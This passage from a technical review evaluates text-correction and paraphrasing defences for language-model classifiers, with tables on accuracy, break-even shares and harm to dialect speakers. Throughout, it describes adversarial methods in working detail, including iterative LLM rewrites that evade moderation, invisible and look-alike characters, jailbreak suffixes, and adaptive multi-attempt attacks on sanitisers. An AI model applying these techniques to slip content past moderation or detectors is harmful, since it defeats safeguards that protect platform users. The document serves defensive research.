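The rates without a corrector come from the ensemble, in which the attacker gets nine attempts at each text. Two of these rates, 75.23% and 39.61%, are identical to figures that Xu and colleagues published, so Lin and colleagues may have copied them instead of running the attack again. The rates with LLAMOS appear to come from a single instruction for each task, the most damaging of the nine. On SST-2, GPT-3.5 labelled 97.66% of unattacked reviews correctly. The most damaging instruction there was to append a handle, and accuracy with LLAMOS under that attack was 74.45%. This implies an attack success rate of 1 − 74.45/97.66 = 23.77%, which matches the table. The same calculation reproduces eleven of the twelve rates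 with LLAMOS.

An attacker who can use all nine instructions does at least as well as one who uses only the best, so the ensemble's true success rate against LLAMOS on SST-2 is at least 23.77%. If the instructions succeeded independently of each other, the rate would be about 79%, which is higher than without the corrector. The true rate is probably lower than 79%, because several instructions tend to succeed on the same vulnerable texts. The published numbers don't show whether LLAMOS reduces the full ensemble's success rate, or by how much.

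The accuracy figures have the same problem. GPT-3.5's reported accuracy on SST-2 rises from 42.97% under attack to 82.52% with LLAMOS, but the first figure corresponds to the ensemble's 56% success rate and the second is the average accuracy across the nine separate instructions.

### Which edits LLAMOS handled best

The accuracies with LLAMOS can at least be compared with each other. This table shows accuracy on SST-2, averaged over the three instructions at each level.

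| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, few-shot attack | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-2, few-shot attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 86.98% | 82.29% | 83.59% | 85.16% |
| Word | 80.72% | 74.90% | 85.03% | 79.13% |
| Sentence | 79.86% | 59.94% | 84.62% | 68.96% |

The paper's text gives the lowest accuracy on LLaMA-2 as 86.96%, but its table shows 68.96%. The figure in the text is probably a typo with two digits swapped, since 86.96% would be higher than every LLaMA-2 result with the corrector.

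The results are also inconsistent about whether adding worked examples strengthens the attack on LLaMA-2. LLAMOS reportedly cut the ensemble attack's success rate from 66.77% to 21.18% without the examples, and from 48.39% to 37.82% with them (the few-shot version). These figures imply that the examples weakened the attack on the undefended model. But the accuracy table shows the opposite, with LLaMA-2 scoring 47.93% without the examples and 30.42% with them. One of the tables probably has its rows reversed.

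Sentence-level edits were the hardest to defend against under the few-shot attack. On GPT-3.5, accuracy with LLAMOS was 58.77% after a paraphrase and 49.86% after a change of syntax. These edits can leave the text free of errors, so spelling rules help little. Under the zero-shot attack, accuracy on RTE, QQP and QNLI was only 4 to 6 points lower after sentence-level edits than after character-level edits.

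Accuracy also varied among character-level attacks. It was 96.09% when the attack misspelt words but 75.78% when it changed up to two letters. Changing letters can produce another real word, as with "bad" and "sad", and a spelling rule would not detect that change.

LLAMOS failed to delete some of the extra characters at the end of the review, although they should be easy to remove. This limited accuracy to 89.06%, and to 66.41% under the few-shot attack. The follow-up prompt that describes the harmful symbols raised accuracy to 97.66%, and to 92.19% under the few-shot attack.

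The paper doesn't report GPT-3.5's accuracy against each instruction without LLAMOS, and that comparison is needed to show that a separate corrector helps. The 96.09% for misspelt words is close to the 97.66% for unattacked text, but GPT-3.5 might have scored 96% on the misspelt reviews by itself. The samples were also small. All the character-level accuracies for GPT-3.5 match whole numbers of texts out of 128, so their margin of error is about 5 to 8 points.

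On one of the MNLI tasks, average accuracy under attack with LLAMOS was 67.44%, slightly above the 66.41% that GPT-3.5 scored on unattacked text. This could be chance, or the corrector may have done some of the classifying.

### The five-round contest

Lin and colleagues also tested LLAMOS against an attacker that alters its corrected texts. In each round, LLAMOS corrects the texts and the classifier labels them. The attacker, another language model, then receives the corrected texts with their true labels and changes at most two letters in each to make the classifier give the opposite label. The classifier labels the altered texts before LLAMOS can correct them again.

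| Round | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.09% | 56.25% |
| 2 | 84.38% | 43.53% |
| 3 | 83.59% | 45.93% |
| 4 | 91.41% | 50.34% |
| 5 | 90.63% | 28.13% |

After each attack, before LLAMOS corrected the text again, accuracy fell to between 28% and 56%. Each later correction brought it back to between 84% and 91%. In a deployed system, the corrector runs immediately before the classifier, so an outside attacker cannot edit the text between the two. The middle column is therefore the relevant one for such a system.

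The low figures show that correcting a text gives it no lasting protection. If a platform publishes corrected posts, someone can alter and resubmit them, and the corrector has to correct them again. In one example, the attacker repeatedly changes "appreciate" to "depreciate" in a sentence about not needing to know music to appreciate a film, and LLAMOS keeps changing it back. Lin and colleagues point out that such exchanges could go on forever.

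The contest doesn't show how well LLAMOS would defend against an adaptive attack. The attacker tried to fool the classifier with uncorrected text and never checked which changes would remain after another correction. The two-letter limit also meant the contest tested only character-level edits.

### Warnings, typo correction and altered instructions

A developer can also defend a language-model classifier by changing its prompt. Studnia, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Defense in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested prompts that warn the classifier about adversarial content, typo correction by neural models (including the classifier itself), and fine-tuning on corrupted inputs. They report that these defences increased robustness by up to 20%. That is the maximum across all three, so it doesn't show how much typo correction contributed. A warning needs no extra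 model call, so if it works as well as a corrector, the corrector is unnecessary.

In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) asked models to correct their instructions instead of the texts they classify. The DeepWordBug attack could turn "Evaluate the sentiment of the given text" into "Evaluane the sentiment", and TextFooler could turn it into "Estimating the emotion". Such changes can affect the classification of every text, because the same instruction accompanies them all.

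The researchers tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5, a smaller Google model, on SST-2, QNLI and CoLA. They showed the model some worked examples and asked it to restore the instruction. In the repeated version, the model corrected its own output until nothing changed, up to five times. The results show the relative drop in accuracy,

drop = 1 − (accuracy with the altered instruction / accuracy with the original instruction),

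so lower figures are better.

| Defence | Drop under TextFooler | Drop under DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% |
| One correction | 13.0% | 1.6% |
| Repeated correction | 12.5% | 1.5% |
| Repeated correction by a fine-tuned model | 7.2% | 3.0% |
| Vote over several rewordings | 13.0% | 3.7% |
| Refilling words to make the instruction more predictable | 18.2% | 11.0% |

Repeated correction removed about four-fifths of the damage from misspellings but little more than a quarter of that from word swaps. Almost all of the improvement came from the first pass. Fine-tuning improved performance on word swaps but worsened it on misspellings.

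Replacing words with more predictable ones worsened results under both attacks. The program chose words that made the instruction more probable under a language model, but it didn't use the model to recover what the author meant, so the replacements can make an instruction read more like ordinary English while describing the wrong task.

These results show that a model can sometimes correct wording that would have misled it. When Llama 3 repeatedly corrected its own instructions, its average performance drop across attacks and tasks shrank from 19.2% to 11.9%. A classifier can therefore benefit from an explicit correction step even when no stronger model is available. Correcting the instruction also avoids the problem with CoLA, whose labels depend on grammatical errors, because the model never edits the sentences it has to judge. However, a corrector for incoming text has to run on every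 message, rather than just once as it does for a fixed instruction.

### Text corrections in a citation network

The corrector in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* protects models that classify research papers by their text and citation links. These models were very sensitive to altered text. On the CiteSeer dataset, look-alike characters reduced the accuracy of LLaGA, one of the two models tested, from 71% to 32%. Hidden control characters that make scrambled text display in the correct order reduced it to 20%.

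The proposed defence uses GPT-4 Turbo to correct the text, and a separate program removes links between papers with dissimilar content. In the main test, the two steps together raised LLaGA's accuracy on CiteSeer from 50% to 56%. But the attack in that test, MetaAttack, changes only the links, so GPT-4 Turbo had no adversarial text to repair. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo can undo the look-alike or reordering attacks.

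### When the classifier can read through the noise

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, measured how well language models tolerate extreme character noise. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible character in a set of school maths problems. The text looks normal to people, but a model receives "the" as separate letters with meaningless symbols between them. The first three models in the table were allowed to reason before answering.

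| Model | No noise | 1 inserted | 2 inserted | 3 inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Tolerance depends on the model family as well as size, since Llama 3.1 70B did far worse than the smaller Qwen3-30B. Splitting the words into separate letters caused little of the damage, because Llama 3.1 70B still scored 88.3% when the researchers did this without adding symbols. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers the explanation that models rebuild whole words from letters in their internal layers before using them.

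Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 57.5% to 72.8% with one inserted character, but only from 7.0% to 10.0% with two. For Llama 3.1 70B with one inserted character, the instruction raised accuracy from 10.0% to 16.2%, and a worked example raised it to 50.8%. These models evidently had some ability to repair text but did not use it until prompted to.

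Rewriting the text helped only when the rewrite was accurate. With reasoning mode off and no instruction to clean the text, Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version of about two-thirds of the problems. It solved 93% of those it had cleaned correctly, 28% of those it had cleaned with errors, and 33% of those it had not rewritten. Some problems may be easier both to read and to solve, so the rewriting may not account for the whole difference. But a faulty rewrite was no better than none, which is a concern for separate correctors too.

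Classifiers may tolerate more noise than these figures suggest, because a sentiment classifier can often work with half the words, whereas solving a maths problem requires every number. Long documents could be harder, though. When Zhuo and colleagues put irrelevant background before each problem and added the noise to both, Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one inserted character fell from 57.5% to as low as 22.3%.

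A separate corrector is redundant if the classifier already reads the noisy text correctly, or if adding one line to its prompt has the same effect. It is more useful when the classifier is much weaker than the corrector, or returns only a label and cannot write out a cleaned text first. For this attack, a short program can delete the invisible characters, so neither model needs to repair the text.

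### Models and tests from 2026

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that return only a probability, an option or a rating. These models cannot write out a corrected text before answering, so any explicit correction needs a separate step. The main target was Jev, the best-known model of this kind, and the tasks included moderating content and sorting support requests.

Each attack used Jev's answers to guide further attempts. Changing characters altered 24.1% of Jev's correct decisions, replacing words with synonyms altered 9.1%, and paraphrasing a sentence altered 8.0%. Repeating identical requests altered only 0.17%. Successful character attacks needed a median of 578 queries, and successful synonym attacks needed a median of 109. With a single attempt and no search, the three methods together succeeded about 0.8% of the time.

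Hu and colleagues did not test a corrector, but even a perfect one could restore only the 9.1% of correct decisions that Jev lost to synonym swaps in their tests. By comparison, an undefended BERT lost 86.6% of its correct labels on short film reviews to TextFooler. Part of the difference comes from stricter checking. Hu and colleagues discarded edits that changed the correct answer, including 31% of the synonym attacks, and a similar check by Zhou and colleagues removed most of TextFooler's successes. The remaining gap suggests that Jev is harder to fool with synonyms than BERT, but by much less than the original figures imply.

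The altered texts that the search produced for Jev also worked on other models. Without further search, character edits changed 7–13% of correct decisions on eight open models, synonyms changed 3–10% and paraphrases changed 5–14%. A corrector might recover some of these decisions, but it would have to avoid changing many of those that the attacks left intact.

*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tested attacks that disguise maths problems as coding tasks but leave them recognisable to people as maths. The easiest level used coding vocabulary, the next used a different structure, and the hardest used a different genre of writing.

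| Classifier | Vocabulary | Structure | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| GPT-5-Nano | 93% | 64% | 34% |
| Small trained classifier | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0% |

GPT-5 had almost no room to improve on the first two disguises. The trained classifier had a lot, but a developer who could afford to run GPT-5 as its corrector could use GPT-5 as the classifier instead. Even GPT-5 mislabelled about a third of the problems in the genre disguise. A grammar corrector probably would not reduce those errors, because a maths problem written in the style of a coding task may contain no grammatical mistakes.

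## What correction costs on ordinary text

Most texts that reach a deployed corrector come from people who aren't attacking the classifier. The corrector's edits usually don't change the label these texts receive. Sometimes they turn a correct label into a wrong one, and occasionally they fix a mistake that the classifier would have made on the original. The defence's harm to ordinary users is the number of labels it makes wrong minus the number it fixes.

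### Rare words and non-standard English

Correctors tend to replace uncommon words with common ones, even when the uncommon word is right. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of cleaning up typed instructions to a robot. Their attacker makes a small change, such as misspelling "stove" as "staove", so that the robot puts a bowl where the attacker wants. They tried five ways of cleaning the instruction and let the attacker search for changes that still worked after the cleaning.

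| Cleaning step | Success kept on unattacked instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 95.1% |
| Standardise unusual characters | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Tidy the spacing | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Remove punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Correct the spelling | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replace with the nearest approved command | 94.2% | 7.4% |

Every step that gave more protection also did more harm on ordinary text. None of the steps uses a language model. The spelling corrector replaces an unknown word with the closest one on a short list for the scene. Puthumanaillam and colleagues warn that if the list includes "pen" but not "pan", the instruction "put the pan on the tray" could become "put the pen on the tray". The example is hypothetical, and they don't report how many tasks were lost this way.

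A language model has a far larger vocabulary than that list and can use context to determine that "pan" makes sense. But a moderation system also receives surnames, brand names and new slang that may not have been in the model's training data. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* reports a false-repair rate of 22–25% even with a full dictionary.

Non-standard grammar is much more common than rare words. Tan, Joty and colleagues point out in *It's Morphin' Time!* (2020) that two-thirds of English speakers speak it as a second language. These speakers and speakers of many dialects often vary word endings. Tan and colleagues built an attack that changes only word endings. It turns "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" into "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and a corrector cannot determine whether an attacker or a learner wrote that.

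Correcting such a sentence may help the learner. When Tan and colleagues changed word endings at random, without trying to fool the BERT model they were testing, its score for answering questions about a passage fell from 81.2 to 74.1 out of 100. The test changed more endings than most speakers would, but the drop suggests that models trained on standard English already work less well for these writers. Standardising their grammar could recover some of that loss.

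Correction does more harm when the non-standard wording carries meaning. If a paraphrase turns "this track is sick" into "this track is disgusting", a sentiment classifier will label the praise as negative. Some prompts make this more likely. *Reformulation is All You Need*, for example, prompts GPT-4o to remove distinctive style and rhetorical flourishes, which can include the signs of sarcasm.

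Overall accuracy can hide this kind of damage. Suppose 5% of texts are in a dialect and the corrector causes the classifier to mislabel an extra fifth of them. Clean accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although the system now works much worse for people who write in that dialect.

### When mistakes are evidence

Some classifiers depend on features that a corrector removes. Those trained on the CoLA dataset are an extreme case, because its labels depend on grammatical errors. Detectors of AI-written text have a similar problem, because a language model that rewrites every input makes the human-written ones partly AI-written.

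The effect of correction on phishing filters is less clear. Bad spelling used to give many phishing emails away, so correcting it could remove a useful clue, but it could also help the filter recognise words that a scammer has disguised. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, compared filters with and without correction. They used the spelling package autocorrect and a program that separates words run together, not a language model. The filters with correction were also trained on corrected emails, so the test doesn't show what happens when a developer puts a corrector in front of an existing filter.

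They tested the filters on 22,458 legitimate emails and 4,491 phishing emails, mostly from later years than the training emails. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, first without correction and then with it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged emails that are phishing, and recall, the share of phishing emails that are flagged. Each column shows results for a different way of turning an email into numbers. TF-IDF weights 100 characteristic terms by how often they appear. Word2Vec and GloVe represent each word as a list of numbers and average the lists across the email. The Word2Vec lists were learned from these emails, and the GloVe lists from general text.

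| Type of filter | TF-IDF | Word2Vec | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.98 → 79.99 | 84.09 → 82.91 | 80.13 → 77.27 |
| Support vector machine | 79.90 → 81.18 | 82.42 → 84.08 | 81.10 → 81.77 |
| Random forest | 77.35 → 82.66 | 80.57 → 80.56 | 75.50 → 74.94 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.62 → 71.55 | 81.44 → 77.24 | 64.35 → 73.10 |
| Neural network | 77.64 → 81.65 | 86.64 → 84.39 | 78.50 → 82.09 |

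Kulal and colleagues write that the filters trained on corrected text "consistently outperformed" the others. But six of the fifteen did worse in this test, including the best one, the neural network with Word2Vec.

The scores fit the idea that misspellings can help a filter classify emails. With TF-IDF, a misspelt "account" usually doesn't match any of the 100 terms, so correcting it lets the filter use the word. All five TF-IDF scores rose after correction. Word2Vec learned a separate representation for every misspelling in the training emails, so those filters could use misspellings as clues. Four of their five scores fell after correction, one by only 0.01 points.

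The F1 score doesn't show how correction changed the best filter's mistakes. Recall rose from 90.09% to 93.12%, but precision fell from 83.44% to 77.16%. These percentages imply that the filter caught about 136 more phishing emails and wrongly flagged about 435 more legitimate ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to miss a phishing email compared with losing a legitimate one.

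Correction also lowered recall on emails with few mistakes to correct. On 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, recall fell for four of the five Word2Vec filters. The support vector machine caught all 88 before correction and 81 after, while nearest neighbours fell from 82 to 41. The neural network improved from 86 to 88. Language models write phishing emails without the old spelling mistakes, so those mistakes are becoming a less useful clue even without correction.

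### Training on raw text, classifying corrected text

A training-free corrector creates a mismatch because the classifier learned from raw text but receives edited text. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such mismatches affect a detector of AI-written text. Their corrector is a short program that replaces look-alike characters, deletes invisible ones and standardises punctuation and spacing. They applied it to the training texts, the texts to be classified, both or neither.

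The table covers the four detectors without additional hand-built features. It gives the percentage of AI-written texts that each detector caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones.

| Training texts | Texts to classify | Unattacked texts | All texts, including attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | 97.17 | 93.78 |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.98 | 96.57 |
| Normalised | Normalised | 95.44 | 94.52 |
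| Normalised | Raw | 95.28 | 79.48 |

In the second row, a detector trained on raw text classifies normalised text, which is the mismatch a training-free corrector creates. This setup gave the best overall result and lowered the score on unattacked text by only 0.19 points. Random variation between training runs can't explain that drop, because the first two rows use the same trained detector. Such variation is large here, with three runs of one version differing by up to 10.68 points, so small differences between detectors trained on raw and on normalised text are weak evidence that either is better.

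The opposite mismatch, in the last row, did serious damage, but only under attack. The training data included attacked texts, and normalising turned many of them into exact copies of the originals, so the researchers removed the copies as duplicates. The detector therefore never learned to recognise look-alike and invisible characters. In raw text, it caught only 11.05% of texts with look-alikes and 1.12% of those with invisible spaces.

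These results don't carry over directly to language models. Mady and colleagues' program leaves ordinary English almost unchanged and so creates hardly any mismatch on unattacked text, whereas a paraphrase changes most of the wording. In *Text Laundering*, the effect of ChatGPT paraphrases on clean accuracy ranged from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.6, though the gains may be due to chance.

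The loss was larger in an early test where the second model had to carry out instructions instead of choosing a label. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase instructions before another model answered them. The paraphrasing was meant to break up the gibberish that attackers append to harmful requests, and it cut the attack success rate for the chatbot Vicuna from 79% to 5%. But performance on harmless instructions fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco.

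Part of the loss may come from GPT-3.5 occasionally answering an instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its instruction and thanked the user for the information. Current models probably make this mistake less often. Paraphrasing also does less harm to classification, because a film review can lose some detail and still be clearly positive, while an instruction may lose a detail needed to answer it.

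Jain and colleagues also tried splitting words into smaller fragments than the model normally receives, without changing the wording. On a benchmark that compares answers with those of a reference model, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.41% to 47.64% and Guanaco's from 53.23% to 48.94%. A model can therefore perform worse when the form of its input is unfamiliar, even if the text hasn't changed.

### When correction pays

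Whether a corrector improves overall accuracy depends on how many incoming texts are attacks. Let p be that share, G the gain in accuracy on attacked texts and C the loss on the rest, both in percentage points. For every 100 texts, the corrector gains pG correct labels and loses (1 − p)C. It improves accuracy when

pG > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (G + C).

In the invented example from the first section, G is 39 and C is 2, so the break-even share is 2/41, or 4.9%. The same calculation for published results gives the following shares. The attack is TextFooler in every row except the last, where it is DeepWordBug.

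| Corrector and test | G | C | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT paraphrase, BERT, AG News | 63.4 | 1.3 | 2.0% |
| ChatGPT paraphrase, RoBERTa, AG News | 66.5 | 4.3 | 6.1% |
| Three GPT-4o rewrites and a vote, RoBERTa, AG News | 68.95 | 2.16 | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 version of the same, BERT, SST-2 | 69.3 | 2.9 | 4.0% |
| ATINTER, BERT, SST-2 | 19.2 | 0.4 | 2.0% |
| Autocorrect and word splitting, phishing | 37.9 | 1.1 | 2.8% |

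Doing little harm to ordinary text can make up for a modest gain on adversarial text. ATINTER's gain is less than a third of that in the first ChatGPT row, but its break-even share is the same because it leaves most ordinary text unchanged.

The phishing row is for the neural network with Word2Vec and compares two separately trained filters. It assumes that emails labelled correctly despite the attack were still labelled correctly after correction. Phishing made up about a sixth of the test emails, so scammers would have to disguise roughly one phishing email in six for correction to improve overall accuracy.

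C is the less certain of the two quantities. The ChatGPT paraphrase figures seem to come from fewer than 200 unattacked texts, so the measured loss of 1.3 points is compatible with a true loss of anywhere from zero to nearly 5 points. If the loss were 5 points, the break-even share in the first row would be over 7%.

Some papers give no value for C, so readers can't calculate a break-even share from them. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* reports how well a spelling checker restored attacked texts, but not how it affected unattacked ones. Moraffah and colleagues give figures for unattacked text, but these appear to describe the classifiers without GPT-3.5.

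The break-even share is much higher for a classifier that is hard to fool. Jev lost only 9.1% of its correct decisions to synonym swaps, so if correction lowered its accuracy on ordinary text by 2 points, the break-even share would be at least 18%.

The formula treats every mistake as equally harmful, which is rarely true. If a mistake on an attacked text does h times as much harm as one on ordinary text, the condition becomes p > C / (hG + C). In the invented example, the break-even share is 0.5% when h is 10 and 34% when h is 0.1. A bank that wants to stop fraud might set h at 10, while a forum that wants to avoid deleting innocent posts might set it closer to 0.1.

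Even the weighted formula uses averages from a test set. An attacker on a moderated platform disguises only harmful posts, so only the gain on those posts matters, but most published tests attack every class. The share of attacks also changes over time, and few platforms know it. G depends on the attack too, and most of the gains in the table were measured against attackers who prepared their texts without the corrector.

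### Delay and computing cost

A grammar corrector as large as the classifier roughly doubles the computation for each text. The increase is often far greater, because BERT processes a whole text at once to produce a label, while a language model generates the corrected version one token at a time. The delay therefore grows with the length of the text. This may not matter for email, but it would for a live chat filter.

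Tan and colleagues avoided this extra computation by fine-tuning the model itself on altered texts, which API customers can't do. One additional pass through the training data made the model considerably more robust without lowering its performance on unaltered text. The fine-tuned model needs no more computation per text than the original.

Cost per additional correct label is more informative than cost per text. In the invented example, if 10% of texts are attacks, correction gains 3.9 correct labels per 100 texts and loses 1.8, for a net gain of 2.1. The operator therefore pays for about 48 corrections to get one more correct label. If only 6% are attacks, it takes about 217. A vote over three rewrites triples the number of calls to the corrector, so it has to improve accuracy substantially to be worth the expense.

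An operator can include this expense in the break-even formula. Let k be the number of correct labels the operator would give up to avoid paying to correct 100 texts. Correction is then worthwhile when p > (C + k) / (G + C). If k is 0.5, the break-even share in the invented example rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

### Correcting only suspicious texts

Jain and colleagues think paraphrasing is most realistic when combined with a detector, so that only suspicious texts are rewritten. If the detector flags a harmless text by mistake, the system still produces a usable result instead of rejecting the text.

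Correcting only flagged texts could greatly reduce both the harm to ordinary text and the number of texts to correct. Suppose a detector flags 80% of attacked texts and 5% of ordinary ones, and the corrector from the invented example has the same effects on flagged texts as on others. The gain on attacked texts falls from 39 to 31.2 points, but the loss on ordinary texts falls from 2 points to 0.1, and the break-even share of attacks drops to 0.3%. If 2% of incoming texts are attacks, the corrector processes only about 6.5% of all texts.

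This calculation is weakest in its assumption about flagged texts. A detector flags ordinary texts because their wording is unusual, and a corrector is also more likely to damage unusual wording. In the worst case, the detector flags every ordinary text that the corrector would harm. The loss then stays at 2 points while the gain is smaller, so the break-even share rises to 6.0%, which is worse than when every text is corrected.

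Jain and colleagues tested a simple detector that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. It caught almost all of the gibberish strings but also flagged about one harmless instruction in ten. Synonym swaps are less conspicuous than gibberish, so this kind of detector would have to flag even more ordinary text to catch them.

RTD-Guard, a swapped-word detector that Zhu, Li and colleagues published in March 2026, is more promising against word-level attacks. It checks individual words, so it could also mark the ones to reconsider, and the corrector could leave the rest of the text unchanged. It has not yet been tested as the first stage of a corrector.

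Any detector of odd wording is likely to flag sentences such as "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" more often than standard English. Selective correction could therefore spare most users but cause errors mainly for learners and dialect speakers. An operator can check for this by measuring the false-flag rate and clean accuracy separately for these writers.

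## Attacks that still succeed after correction

A corrector can fail even against a fixed attack, which the attacker prepares without using the corrector. Fluent rewrites are the clearest example because they contain no mistakes to correct. An adaptive attacker can also search for wording that the corrector leaves unchanged or misinterprets.

### Fluent rewrites of harmful messages

Sultana and colleagues developed two attacks in which a language model rewrites an entire message. After each attempt, the model is told whether the rewrite fooled the classifier and stayed close to the original meaning, and it tries again for up to eight rounds. Only one of the attacks, Dynamic Deceptor, also analyses why the classifier chose its label. Using GPT-4o, it cost about 7 cents per message, compared with 1.5 cents for the other attack, Static Deceptor.

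The classifiers were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, neither of which was trained for the tasks. The attacks targeted only harmful messages that the classifiers had labelled correctly: spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political statements. Attacking only harmful messages is closer to real use than attacking every class.

Sultana and colleagues also tried PromptAttack on the same messages, in its strongest form and without the filters that normally discard poor rewrites. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of messages in any dataset, whereas Xu and colleagues had reported 75.23% for GPT-3.5 on film reviews. The tasks differ, so better models may not explain the whole drop. But Lin and colleagues tested their corrector, LLAMOS, mainly on PromptAttack. If newer classifiers already withstand that attack, a corrector that stops it adds little protection.

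As a defence, GPT-4o paraphrased each text before classification, with the instruction "Your task is to paraphrase the text provided by the user." The table shows the results when GPT-4o was also the classifier. "Undone" is the mitigation rate.

| Messages | Dynamic Deceptor: success | Undone | Static Deceptor: success | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.51% | 21.57% | 25.25% | 40.00% |
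| Spam, second dataset | 47.36% | 25.19% | 44.06% | 26.98% |
| Hate speech | 96.81% | 2.20% | 92.00% | 3.53% |
| Toxic comments | 75.00% | 1.37% | 75.00% | 7.89% |
| False statements | 65.48% | 10.00% | 63.10% | 1.89% |

With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, paraphrasing undid 14–21% of the attacks on the two spam datasets and at most 4.5% of those on the other datasets.

The samples were small. The SMS percentages are consistent with paraphrasing having undone 11 of 51 successful dynamic attacks and 10 of 25 successful static ones, so the 40% has a margin of error of about 19 points. The static rate is higher mainly because fewer static attacks had succeeded. Of the 99 spam messages that GPT-4o had originally caught, 40 dynamic rewrites and 15 static ones still got through after paraphrasing.

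Paraphrasing probably did better on spam because a spam message needs its offer or its request to call a number, and a paraphrase keeps these. For hateful and toxic text, Sultana and colleagues explain that language models avoid producing offensive output, so their paraphrases tend to neutralise the hostility. This moves the text towards the label the attacker wants. Paraphrasing could also neutralise hateful posts that nobody has disguised, which would make the filter worse on ordinary traffic, but the experiment didn't measure this because it paraphrased only successful attacks.

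Some attacks may have counted as successes because the new label was correct for the rewritten text. When Sultana and colleagues inspected the rewrites, the hateful and toxic ones seemed less aggressive than the originals. In one example, a tweet that insulted a woman while rating her out of ten became a plain rating of "this person". A false claim that a US congressman was responsible for a loan guarantee to a failed solar company became a claim that he had supported the guarantee, which needs a separate fact check. Spam rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, although a spammer could put them back.

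These invalid examples inflate the attack success rates, but they probably don't explain why paraphrasing did so little. On hate speech, it undid 2 of 91 dynamic attacks. Even if only half of the 91 rewrites were still hateful, including both that paraphrasing undid, the mitigation rate would be about 4%.

A system that corrects only suspicious texts would have missed most of these rewrites. Sultana and colleagues tested detectors that flag text to which a language model assigns low probability, set to flag at most 1% of genuine messages. The detectors missed 77–100% of the rewrites, depending on the dataset and classifier. When the researchers instead asked a language model whether a message contained adversarial changes, it missed 92–100% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged up to 32% of genuine messages.

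None of these experiments tested grammar correction. A grammar corrector would probably return most of the rewrites almost unchanged, because they are fluent. Attackers who prefer word swaps can choose a method that leaves few errors. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, readers found grammar errors in 55.4% of texts from BERT-Attack but in 16.4% of those from CLARE, another word-level attack.

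### Paraphrasing AI-written text

With detectors of AI-written text, a corrector can cause a failure that the attack did not. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested the idea that an attacker can craft a document to evade a detector but can't control how a paraphraser will reword it. The study used 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents, along with versions of the machine-written ones that an attacker had already paraphrased. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that gives higher scores to text that looks machine-written, scored five new paraphrases of each document instead of the original.

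| Machine-written documents | AUC, original document | AUC, five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Unattacked | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Paraphrased by the attacker | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The attack failed, since the detector separated attacked documents from human ones as well as before, but the defence made detection much worse. On unattacked documents, it lowered the average score of machine-written text from 4.56 to −0.50 and that of human text from −0.24 to −1.68, which shrank the gap from 4.80 to 1.18. A paraphrase has the style of the model that wrote it, whether a person or a machine wrote the original, so paraphrasing hides the difference the detector relies on.

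### Attacks that a cleaning step was not built for

A corrector designed around known attacks may do much worse on others. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested this with Laya, an open model that, like Jev, chooses among named options without writing text. They applied 81 kinds of edit to 566 synthetic texts. Some edits added a sentence meant to steer the choice, some altered the characters, and others added filler.

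Researchers grouped the edits into families and used only four of them to write a sanitiser, a program that cleans the text before it reaches Laya. They finalised its code before testing it on any of the other families. On their fine-tuned version of Laya, the sanitiser cut the success of familiar attacks by 72%, but cut the success of unfamiliar attacks that added sentences by only 27%. The 27% may overstate how well the sanitiser handles unfamiliar attacks, because the researchers knew what the other families were when they wrote it.

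Averages like these greatly understate the risk from an attacker who can make several attempts. With the sanitiser in place, a typical unfamiliar sentence succeeded on 18.3% of texts. When the attacker could try 34 of them on each text and keep the best, the success rate was 84.2%. If the 34 attempts had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on 99.9% of texts. The actual rate was lower because some texts resist most of the sentences.

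Training the model on attacked examples from the same four families protected against new wording better than cleaning did. Unfamiliar added sentences succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 33% against a model trained on unaltered copies. The training helped much less against character edits, which still made 20% of the model's correct answers wrong, down from 25%. With 34 attempts per text, the attacker still succeeded 58% of the time.

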